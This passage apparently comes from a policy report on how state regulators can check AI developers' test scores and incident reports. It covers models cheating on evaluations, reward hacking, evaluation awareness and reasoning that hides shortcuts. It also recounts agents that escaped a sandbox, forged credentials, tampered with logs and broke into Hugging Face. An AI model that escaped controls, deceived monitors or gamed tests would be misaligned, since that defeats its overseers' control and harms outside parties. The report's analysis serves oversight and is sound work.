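1.96² × 0.45 × 0.55 / 0.10² ≈ 96.

The Wilson method needs slightly fewer tasks, about 88. But both figures assume that the larger test also produces a score of 45%. A model whose true rate is 45% will score lower than that about half the time, so a tester who wants an 80% chance of a clear answer should plan for roughly 180 tasks. Ten attempts at each of the original 60 tasks would not be a substitute, because they would improve the estimate for those 60 but provide little information about the rest of the pool.

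The 95% standard is only a convention. An official could reasonably send the developer a list of questions based on the evidence in this example, but would need more evidence to accuse the company in court of crossing its own threshold.

### When both sides use the same tasks

If the tester runs the developer's own 60 tasks, the official can compare the results task by task. This is a paired analysis, and it removes the chance that one side drew easier tasks. Suppose the results were as follows:

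| | Tester's run solved it | Tester's run failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer's run solved it** | 10 | 2 |
| **Developer's run failed** | 17 | 31 |

The totals are still 12 and 27. The 41 tasks on which the two runs agree don't affect the size of the gap, which comes entirely from the other 19. The standard error is now

√(17 + 2 − (17 − 2)² / 60) / 60 ≈ 0.065,

and the interval narrows to about 12 to 38 points. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results like these, treats each of the 19 tasks as a coin toss between two equally good set-ups. A split as lopsided as 17 to 2 would happen less than once in 1,000 tries.

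Pairing can also widen the interval. If the model had solved none of the same tasks in both runs, the interval would widen to about 6 to 44 points, and the official should suspect that the two sides had tested different versions of the model. The main practical benefit of pairing is a list of 17 tasks that the model solved for the tester but not for the developer, which the official can use to decide which transcripts to request. However, a paired analysis needs results for every task, and the statutes require only a summary.

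### Explaining the gap

The first explanation to check for a difference in scores is that one tester elicited the model's abilities better. A model can rarely solve hard tasks by accident, so a properly earned high score shows that it has the ability, while a low score may only show that the tester didn't try hard enough. The developer therefore has something to explain when an outsider gets a higher score than it did. The official learns little from a lower outside score, because the developer knows its model better and may simply have used it better.

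The high score may be partly due to cheating, though. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, checked 1,518 transcripts from 22 models working on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Some models had searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the test system's files. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% without the passes that involved cheating. If the same share of the 27 successes in the invented example were cheats, about 17 would remain. That is 28% of the tasks, below the developer's threshold.

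Government testers face this problem too. AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cyber tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most did not disclose it when asked. Reading every transcript is slow, and both human and AI reviewers can miss a cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants shortcuts in its tasks, and software automatically detects when a model uses one. Before relying on a surprising score, a state office should at least ask the tester how it checked for cheating.

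Two competent testers can also get different results for reasons nobody has fully explained. CAISI's July 8 report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Later that month, the same model scored 24.4% in a joint test by CAISI and AISI, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. That gap is a little larger than chance would usually produce if the second measurement was about as precise as the first. A state would waste a lot of time if it treated every three-point gap as suspicious.

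A gap between two scores can't prove that a developer's report was false, which is the explanation that matters most legally. A developer that didn't test its model hard enough may well have believed its result, and the good-faith exemption could then protect it. An internal run with a higher score that the developer left out of its summary would be much stronger evidence. It is therefore usually sensible to respond to an unexplained gap by requesting records, and the comparison helps keep that request narrow.

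### Outside tests that a state could use now

CAISI has the best access to unreleased American models. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the center describes the companies' participation as voluntary. States see little of this work. The center's detailed public reports from July are about Chinese models and include American models mainly for comparison. The White House has not published the framework for federal testing that it finalized in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

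AISI publishes more about American models, especially on cyberattacks. In biology, the nonprofit SecureBio tests models for developers, sometimes before release. METR, a research nonprofit, studies whether AI agents can act on their own and escape human control. Gray Swan's tracker, launched on December 1, 2026, covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models, including several released in November.

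The table lists the most useful public results.

| Risk | Test | Recent scores | Access | Room left for stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% for an unreleased OpenAI model, as measured by SecureBio | SecureBio runs the test and publishes scores | Plenty of unsolved questions, but the model already beats every expert who took the test |
| Biology | Biological Misuse Safeguards | One attack attempt succeeds 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon, as measured by Gray Swan | Private test items, free results | Little among the leaders, whose failure rates are already low |
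| Cyber | ExploitBench | 76.2% on average for the leading US models in late July | Public test, but CAISI and AISI could switch off the filters | Shrinking fast; the best score in CAISI's report of July 8 was 57.2% |
| Cyber | AISI's cyber ranges | Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 | AISI runs the tests and publishes scores | Models have solved both ranges, though not reliably |
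| Loss of control | Reward Hacking | Agents cheat in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model, as measured by Gray Swan | Private test items, free results | Little among the leaders, whose rates are close to zero |

### Biology and chemistry

SecureBio's virology test covers practical laboratory methods that could serve good or bad purposes, and it leaves out overtly hazardous material. Human experts' scores are no longer a useful upper limit for the test. Officials can still use it to compare models, but knowing that a model beats the experts won't help distinguish it from others, because most new models soon will. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found the same trend more widely, with models outperforming PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments.

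Of the two biology tests in the table, the virology test measures knowledge, while Gray Swan's measures how often an attacker can get past the safeguards. A developer might accurately report that its model has dangerous knowledge and that its safeguards usually hold. An official should compare the first claim with SecureBio's score and the second with Gray Swan's. The rates for a single attempt also make the safeguards look stronger than they would be against an attacker who can try many times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports Gray Swan's finding that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

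Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests and training data, developed the newest chemistry test, DualChem, with CAISI. Scale keeps the test's 600 questions private so that developers can't train on them. The best of about 30 models answered roughly 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), which leaves some room for stronger models to score higher. But the partnership took 20 months, from February 2025 to October 2026, to publish its first benchmark. If a state commissioned its own test, models could easily outgrow it before it was ready.

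None of these tests directly measures uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. Researchers measure uplift by giving one group access to a model and comparing it with a group that has none. NIST announced draft guidance on such studies on November 24 in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until February 22. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) recommends pairing uplift studies with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. A state could eventually compare a developer's uplift study with an independent one, as it does with benchmark scores, although these studies are slow and expensive.

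### Cyberattacks

States have the most outside evidence on cyberattacks, but that evidence goes out of date fastest. Kouremetis notes that Anthropic described Cybench, a set of hacking challenges that developers often cite, as "saturated" when Claude Opus 4.6 came near a 100% pass rate. A saturated test can't distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. In a passage quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI wrote that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can complete on their own has been doubling in a matter of months. AISI added that its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach particular capability thresholds.

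AISI also has 95 shorter tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the hardest ones, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The cyber ranges are more realistic, because a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps through a company's network. GPT-5.5 solved it in 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's later testing, but this sample is so small that the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

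AISI points out that the ranges also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. This matters for a threshold like OpenAI's, which refers to hardened targets. A developer could fairly answer that breaking into an undefended network doesn't meet its definition. An official who wanted to use the ranges would have to ask what the developer's own tests used as a hardened target, and whether the model had succeeded against it.

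Gray Swan's tracker has no cyber benchmark among its four areas of catastrophic risk, which are chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For the models released in November 2026, a state therefore has to rely on the developers' own cyber results until AISI or CAISI publishes newer ones.

### Loss of control

An AI agent is reward hacking when it satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. Gray Swan's benchmark tests 20 models in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Faisal writes that in one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

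OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller ones are harder to interpret. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The 1.1% that Gray Swan measured for GPT-6.2 Sol is just below that interval, and the 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon is just above it. Those two rates have intervals too, so an official shouldn't rely much on the exact ranking near the top.

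These cheating rates measure how a model tends to behave, while most capability thresholds concern what it can do. A low rate can't confirm that a model is unable to act on its own for long periods, which was the disputed point about GPT-5.3-Codex. But the rate is a reasonable check on claims about behavior, such as OpenAI's claim that the same model had shown little tendency toward misalignment. If a developer made that claim about a model that cheated in half of Gray Swan's scenarios, an official would have good reason to ask what the monitoring had covered.

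METR's recent work is closer to an investigation than to a benchmark. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they describe how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate, and how 700 of them joined the attack. They worked from transcripts that no outsider could have obtained by buying access to the model. OpenAI invited them and set the dates that the investigation covered, and a state has no comparable invitation. (Later sections deal with compelling access and with testers' independence.)

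In tests for loss of control, the model may also notice that it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If a model behaves well for both the developer and the outside tester because it recognizes the tests, their scores will agree but both will be wrong.

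### How the Federal Reserve compares its figures with the banks'

Bank regulators have long experience with this kind of comparison. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required the Federal Reserve to test every year whether the largest US banks could survive a severe recession. The Fed writes a scenario, with figures for unemployment, house prices and other conditions. It collects detailed data on each bank's loans and investments in a standard format, and uses its own models to estimate the bank's losses and remaining capital. The largest banks also run the Fed's scenario through their own models and publish the results, so anyone can compare a bank's estimate with the Fed's.

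Bank stress-test results are comparable because both sides start from the same bank on the same date and apply the same recession, so any difference must come mostly from their stress-test models. An AI regulator could make results more comparable, though not fully, by asking developers to identify the exact model version, test and settings behind each score in their reports. New York's office could try to require this under its rulemaking power, while California's could only ask.

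The Fed also decides in advance whose figure counts. Since 2020, its own estimate has helped set how much capital each large bank must hold, even if the bank's model gives a milder result. A bank that disagrees can ask the Fed to reconsider. After Goldman Sachs did so in 2024, the Fed cut one part of the bank's capital requirement from 6.4% to 6.2%. State AI laws have no rule for deciding whose figure counts, so if a developer reports 20% and an outside tester reports 45%, neither figure has priority.

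For years the Fed withheld parts of its models, partly so that banks couldn't arrange their investments to do well on the test. Bank trade groups sued in December 2024 over the lack of transparency and public comment, and in October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models and invite comments on them. AI testers have an even stronger reason for secrecy, since a developer can train a model on any questions that leak. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST's platform also grades models on data that only NIST holds. But if a state attached legal consequences to a secret test, developers would probably object as the banks did. The state could publish its scoring rules and some sample tasks while keeping the rest private.

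The Fed's results are in dollars of capital, and a bank that runs out of capital fails. No AI regulator can copy this advantage yet, because nobody has established how much damage a model could do if it solves 45% of a set of cyber tasks.

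## How far a benchmark result shows danger or safety

A high benchmark score is evidence of danger only if four other things are true:

1. The test measures the ability that matters.
2. The model showed its full ability during the test.
3. The ability makes serious harm more likely in the real world.
4. The developer's safeguards don't hold the ability back.

An official who wants to show that a model is dangerous has to show that it has a dangerous ability, that the ability would help someone do serious harm, and that the safeguards don't work. If the score is high, the official has little need to prove that the tester drew out everything the model could do, because a more skilled tester could only have raised the score. A developer that wants to show its model is safe can dispute any of the three claims. A low score helps it dispute only the first, and only if the test was a good one and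 the tester drew out everything the model could do.

### Leaked answers and misleading measures

A test score can overstate a model's ability if the questions and answers were in its training data, because the model may recall answers it couldn't have worked out. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose 20 of a test's 100 questions have leaked and a model scores 50%. If the model recalled all 20 leaked answers, it solved only 30 of the other 80 questions, or 37.5%. Public tests are most at risk. ExploitBench is public and uses known software flaws, so newer models may have trained on published accounts of some of them.

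Testers can check for contamination by writing new questions of similar difficulty and comparing a model's scores on the old and new ones. They can also keep their questions private, as Scale AI does with its chemistry test. An official who has only a score can do neither. Contamination normally makes a model look more capable than it is, so it is no reason to dismiss a low score. A developer that blames leaked questions for an alarming result should be able to show that the model scores lower on new ones.

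A behavioral test's results can also improve while the behavior itself gets worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before its answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's actual solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

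If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then every 100 at the start became about 126 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who tracked only the model's words would have recorded a large improvement. In a comparable run where the scoring system no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

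This was one small run that Google didn't use for any product, but it is still a good reason to ask how a developer measures behavior. For example, OpenAI reported that its monitoring suggested GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment. An official could ask whether the monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, and whether anything in training had discouraged the model from writing down what it was doing.

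### Whether the model showed its full ability

Developers can usually get a model to show more of its capabilities than outsiders can, partly because they have versions that nobody else gets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company used a "helpful-only variant" with reduced safety training to test how well the model could run a simulated covert influence campaign. A variant like this refuses less, so its score is closer to what the model can do than any score a state office could get with ordinary access.

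Even a skilled tester may run out of hard tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR concluded that it could not set an upper limit without more and harder tasks. A claim of safety depends on that limit, and the test showed only a minimum. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on what it knew about earlier models and on a little information from Anthropic.

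For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) depended even more on Anthropic. It relied mainly on background research and on material the company supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It ran only a few tests of its own, during 10 business days of access. This was probably a sensible use of the time, since the developer's evidence was much richer than anything METR could collect in two weeks. However, an official who reads that outside testing "produced findings consistent with" a developer's own assessment, as Anthropic wrote of Mythos 5.1, shouldn't count the two as fully separate evidence. The version tested can also differ from the one released. In its summary for Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) notes that it evaluated an early snapshot, and its observations date from September 23, nearly seven weeks before the release.

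Models also increasingly recognize tests, and may behave differently when they do. The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's automated audits of its models' behavior. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that this awareness shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects the results:

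| Model | Share of audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of being tested affected what it did. A developer can reply that recognizing a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way in real use, and Anthropic encourages such consistency in the document that sets out how Claude should behave, but that reply doesn't fit these transcripts well. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much, so an official can't correct for it by taking 43% off a score. The figures also come from audits of behavior, so they bear more directly on claims that a model is well behaved than on claims that it can't help make a weapon.

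Developers treat evaluation awareness as a weakness in their evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes among the limitations of its misalignment assessment. The chemical and biological risk assessment in Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. If another developer's report reached a reassuring conclusion without addressing the subject, an official would have good reason to ask why.

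### Whether the ability raises real-world risk

Biology has the best evidence on this point, because researchers have watched people try to use AI in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet without AI. The participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

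Together, the five tasks modeled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce the virus, and measure RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) were switched off, so the experiment tested how much the models' knowledge helped beginners when safeguards didn't interfere.

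The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting a beginner's chances by three quarters to AI multiplying them by more than two and a half.

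Other results were a little more favorable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis only after the experiment, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

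The same generation of models did far better on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test paper reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas. A reader who knew only those two numbers might have expected a beginner with o3 to do well in a laboratory.

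Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask and may miss wrong answers. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The AI group may not have made full use of the models, since 40% of them never uploaded an image for analysis.

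The trial is strong evidence that a benchmark score can't replace a laboratory study, but much weaker evidence that AI is safe. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants also used old models, starting with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 and getting GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. A developer that cited the trial in a 2026 transparency report as evidence about a current model would be overstating what it shows, and the researchers themselves warn against using it to estimate the worst case.

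### The biology judgment on Claude Mythos 5.2

A trial with beginners also provides little evidence about skilled attackers, who are the main concern at the higher of Anthropic's two biology thresholds. Under Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, a model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it could in effect replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and in November it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

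Some of the evidence on Mythos 5.2 came from exercises in which teams of experts used the model for research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes the results. In an exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model still overestimated how new its ideas were and cited research that was only loosely relevant.

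The time savings deserve some caution, because people are poor judges of how they would have done with or without AI. In the Boston trial, people without AI became more convinced over the eight weeks that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. The low feasibility grades are more useful because they assess the work itself rather than what might have happened without the model.

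Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but he asks what result would have triggered the threshold and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". He expects the scores to rise gradually from one model to the next until somebody finds a way around the remaining failures, which will suddenly increase what people can do with the models.

He offers no test of this prediction, but Anthropic's reasoning makes it plausible. The company kept Opus 5.5 below CB-2 partly because the model, according to its system card, "did not improve on several of the weaknesses" that had disqualified Mythos 5.1. If a few weaknesses limit a model, fixing them could matter far more than a modest rise in its average score would suggest. Someone outside the company might even fix them after release, for example a user who combines the model with better tools.

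Anthropic tests every major model before release, so it would probably notice a jump that comes from training without having to predict it, but those tests would miss one that comes from users. In both cases the company has to recognize the result when it sees it, and an official reading the report can't tell whether a feasibility grade of 5 would have been enough. Anthropic's August risk report also lists a recent change to the company's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, so anyone comparing its judgments on different models should check that the threshold was the same.

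### Whether the safeguards hold

The same ability can create different risks depending on who can use it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as a single model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organizations must apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. A test of the model's underlying ability would give both products the same score, even though one would be much more useful than the other to a stranger with bad intentions.

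Safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic loosened the safeguards so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests. The company wanted to stop blocking harmless requests, and it continued to bar work with both good and bad uses, such as virology and toxicology. The change may have made the product more useful without making it more dangerous, but a regulator relying on safeguard tests from before August would have had results for a different system. The state laws require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, and it is unclear whether a change to the filters around a model counts.

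Success rates for individual attacks are easy to misread as well. Gray Swan found that a single attempt to get past GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards succeeds 2.9% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the probability of at least one success in 24 attempts would be

1 − 0.971²⁴ ≈ 0.51, or about 51%.

Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker learns from failures, so later attempts are more likely to succeed, and the company may notice the attempts and close the account. One success may also yield only a small part of what the attacker needs. Even so, a rate of 2.9% doesn't mean the safeguards have a 97.1% chance of holding against a determined person.

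### What a score can justify

An official needs more evidence for actions that would do more harm if the score is misleading. Answering an unnecessary question takes a few hours of the developer's staff time, but a mistaken order to withdraw a model could cost the developer a great deal of money and take a useful product away from its customers.

| Regulatory step | Is a score enough? | What else the official needs |
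|---|---|---|
| Asking the developer to explain a result | Yes | Nothing more |
| Demanding test records | Usually, if the score conflicts with a claim in the report | Legal authority and a reasonably narrow request |
| Seeking a new test | Usually, if the score is near a threshold or the old test has run out of hard tasks | A legal power, or the developer's consent |
| Alleging that the developer broke its framework | Only if the framework sets a limit on that test | Otherwise, evidence of what the developer promised and did |
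| Alleging a false or misleading statement | No | Evidence of what the company's staff knew |
| Requiring stronger safeguards or stopping a release | No | Evidence about real-world harm and current safeguards, and a legal power |
| Accepting that the risk is low | No | Evidence that the test was hard enough and the elicitation strong, or that the safeguards work |

Unusually, an official enforcing a developer's own framework doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous. For example, a properly measured score above xAI's 50% limit on lying was strong evidence that xAI had broken its promise, whether or not the lying could have hurt anyone.

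Stopping a release is harder to justify, but it shouldn't require proof that a disaster would follow. Laboratory trials take months, so an official who waited for one on every new model would get the results after newer models had come out. A high score on new questions, expert exercises that produced workable plans, and a recent test in which attackers repeatedly got past the safeguards might together make a reasonable case for temporary restrictions.

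Officials should be just as careful before closing a file. If a developer reports a low score in biology, officials could ask whether the test used a version of the model that doesn't refuse, whether the strongest models still fail many of the questions, and what result would have changed the developer's mind. If the developer can't answer the last question, it hasn't really used the test to make a decision.

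## Checking incident reports

An incident report describes something a model has done, rather than what a test score suggests it might do, so a single honest report can show that a reassuring risk assessment was wrong. But developers only have to report a "critical safety incident", which is defined so narrowly that OpenAI may not have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

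California's definition, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has four clauses, and the New York State Senate's text contains the same four. Any of the following is a critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
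2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. This has to happen outside an evaluation designed to draw out such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The clauses on model weights and loss of control both require an injury, though one minor injury is enough. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the most capable model in the country, the developer would not have to report the theft to the state until it had hurt someone. The developer might never learn of the injury.

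The catastrophic-risk clause, on its natural reading, applies only to harm above the statutory thresholds. If an AI agent acting alone carried out a cyberattack that cost a bank $900 million, just short of the $1 billion threshold, and injured nobody, none of these three clauses would apply.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone suffers harm. Neither state defines "deceptive techniques" or "loss of control", so the developer has to interpret both before deciding whether to report.

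California's definition used to be wider. In its September 11 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that recent amendments had limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Another change widened the definition by halving the threshold for catastrophic risk, which an earlier analysis by the same committee had put at more than 100 deaths. The committee also wrote in September that incident reporting should help the state deal with potential harms before they become catastrophes, which is hard when three of the four clauses apply only after the harm.

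New York's main difference is that the reporting deadline starts running once a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. City & State (2025) describes this as a concession that legislative leaders won from Governor Hochul, whose own proposal required a report only when an incident had definitely taken place. In both states, a developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report but doesn't have to.

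### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026, begins two months before the attack. On May 8, during a training run, an agent that couldn't open some Google Drive links tried to break into Artifactory, a service that supplied isolated agents with software packages. It failed but left a file behind. On May 12, another agent used Artifactory to post a request for a missing file, and other agents soon turned such notes into a message board. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time.

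OpenAI had two more warnings. On June 27 a security alert led staff to ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They saw agents using Artifactory as a message board but advised that the evaluation could continue. On July 5, after Artifactory crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline, made some fixes and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

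Between July 11 and July 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to look for the answers to ExploitGym. They used login credentials exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

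Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. It knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model the system used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert on July 19 started an investigation that traced the attack to OpenAI's own agents on July 20. OpenAI told the public on July 21. If the attack was a critical safety incident and OpenAI discovered it on July 20, the company had to report it to California by August 4.

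On August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Three of the four clauses clearly support him:

| Clause | What the record shows | Report required? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or altered weights | No known theft of weights and no known injury | No |
| Catastrophic risk comes true | An unsupervised cyberattack, but no known damage anywhere near $1 billion | No |
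| Loss of control | Agents escaped OpenAI's control, but nobody is known to have been hurt | No |
| Deception of the developer | Agents tried to hide their cheating from automated graders and forged credentials | Arguable |

### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) tests the deception clause against the facts known in July. It notes that public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

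OpenAI's August report largely answers that. Models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide from the evaluator that they had got an answer by cheating. Their reasoning openly described these attempts. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers, and none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. But the clause doesn't require the deception to succeed, and an automated grader could reasonably count as part of a developer's monitoring.

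The forged credentials are further evidence. In June an agent sent Artifactory a forged access token and received a valid one with administrator rights. The agent deceived OpenAI's software to defeat its controls, although a developer could argue that tricking a program isn't the same as deceiving the company. If this kind of forgery counts as deception, the clause covers many ordinary hacking techniques whenever a model uses them on its own developer.

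The exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI much, because it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking of assigned targets, not deception of OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports, however, that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

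The hardest requirement to satisfy is a materially increased catastrophic risk, as Arnold and Llerena also concluded. The deception itself has to show the increased risk, and clumsy tampering that never reached the real logs may not show much. OpenAI found that the models could become more than 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when it added the instructions and tools that ChatGPT normally has. However, the definition of catastrophic risk includes a developer's internal use of a model, and these agents were running without those instructions and tools. OpenAI called their abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape".

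So the law didn't clearly require a report, but the case for one was better than Snow's answer suggests. It became stronger after he spoke, when METR's investigators reported in late August that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. New York's law wasn't yet in force, but it would have made a duty to report somewhat more likely, since OpenAI would have needed only a reasonable belief. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack.

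### Other escapes in 2026

In April a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from a sealed-off computer and send a message. KQED reports that the model did so and then found a way onto the wider internet. The exception for evaluations fits this case much better because the researcher had asked for an escape, but it fits less well for the steps the model took beyond its instructions.

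On July 20, a day before the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI announced that it had paused another unreleased model after the model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their AI systems had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' production systems. Mission Local also cites a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to autonomous agents that hijacked a German website in May. It says SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

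Too little is public about the Anthropic, Meta and German cases to check them against each clause. None involved a known injury, so any duty to report would probably have depended on whether the models deceived their developers, which an outsider is unlikely to know.

### How an unreported incident comes to light

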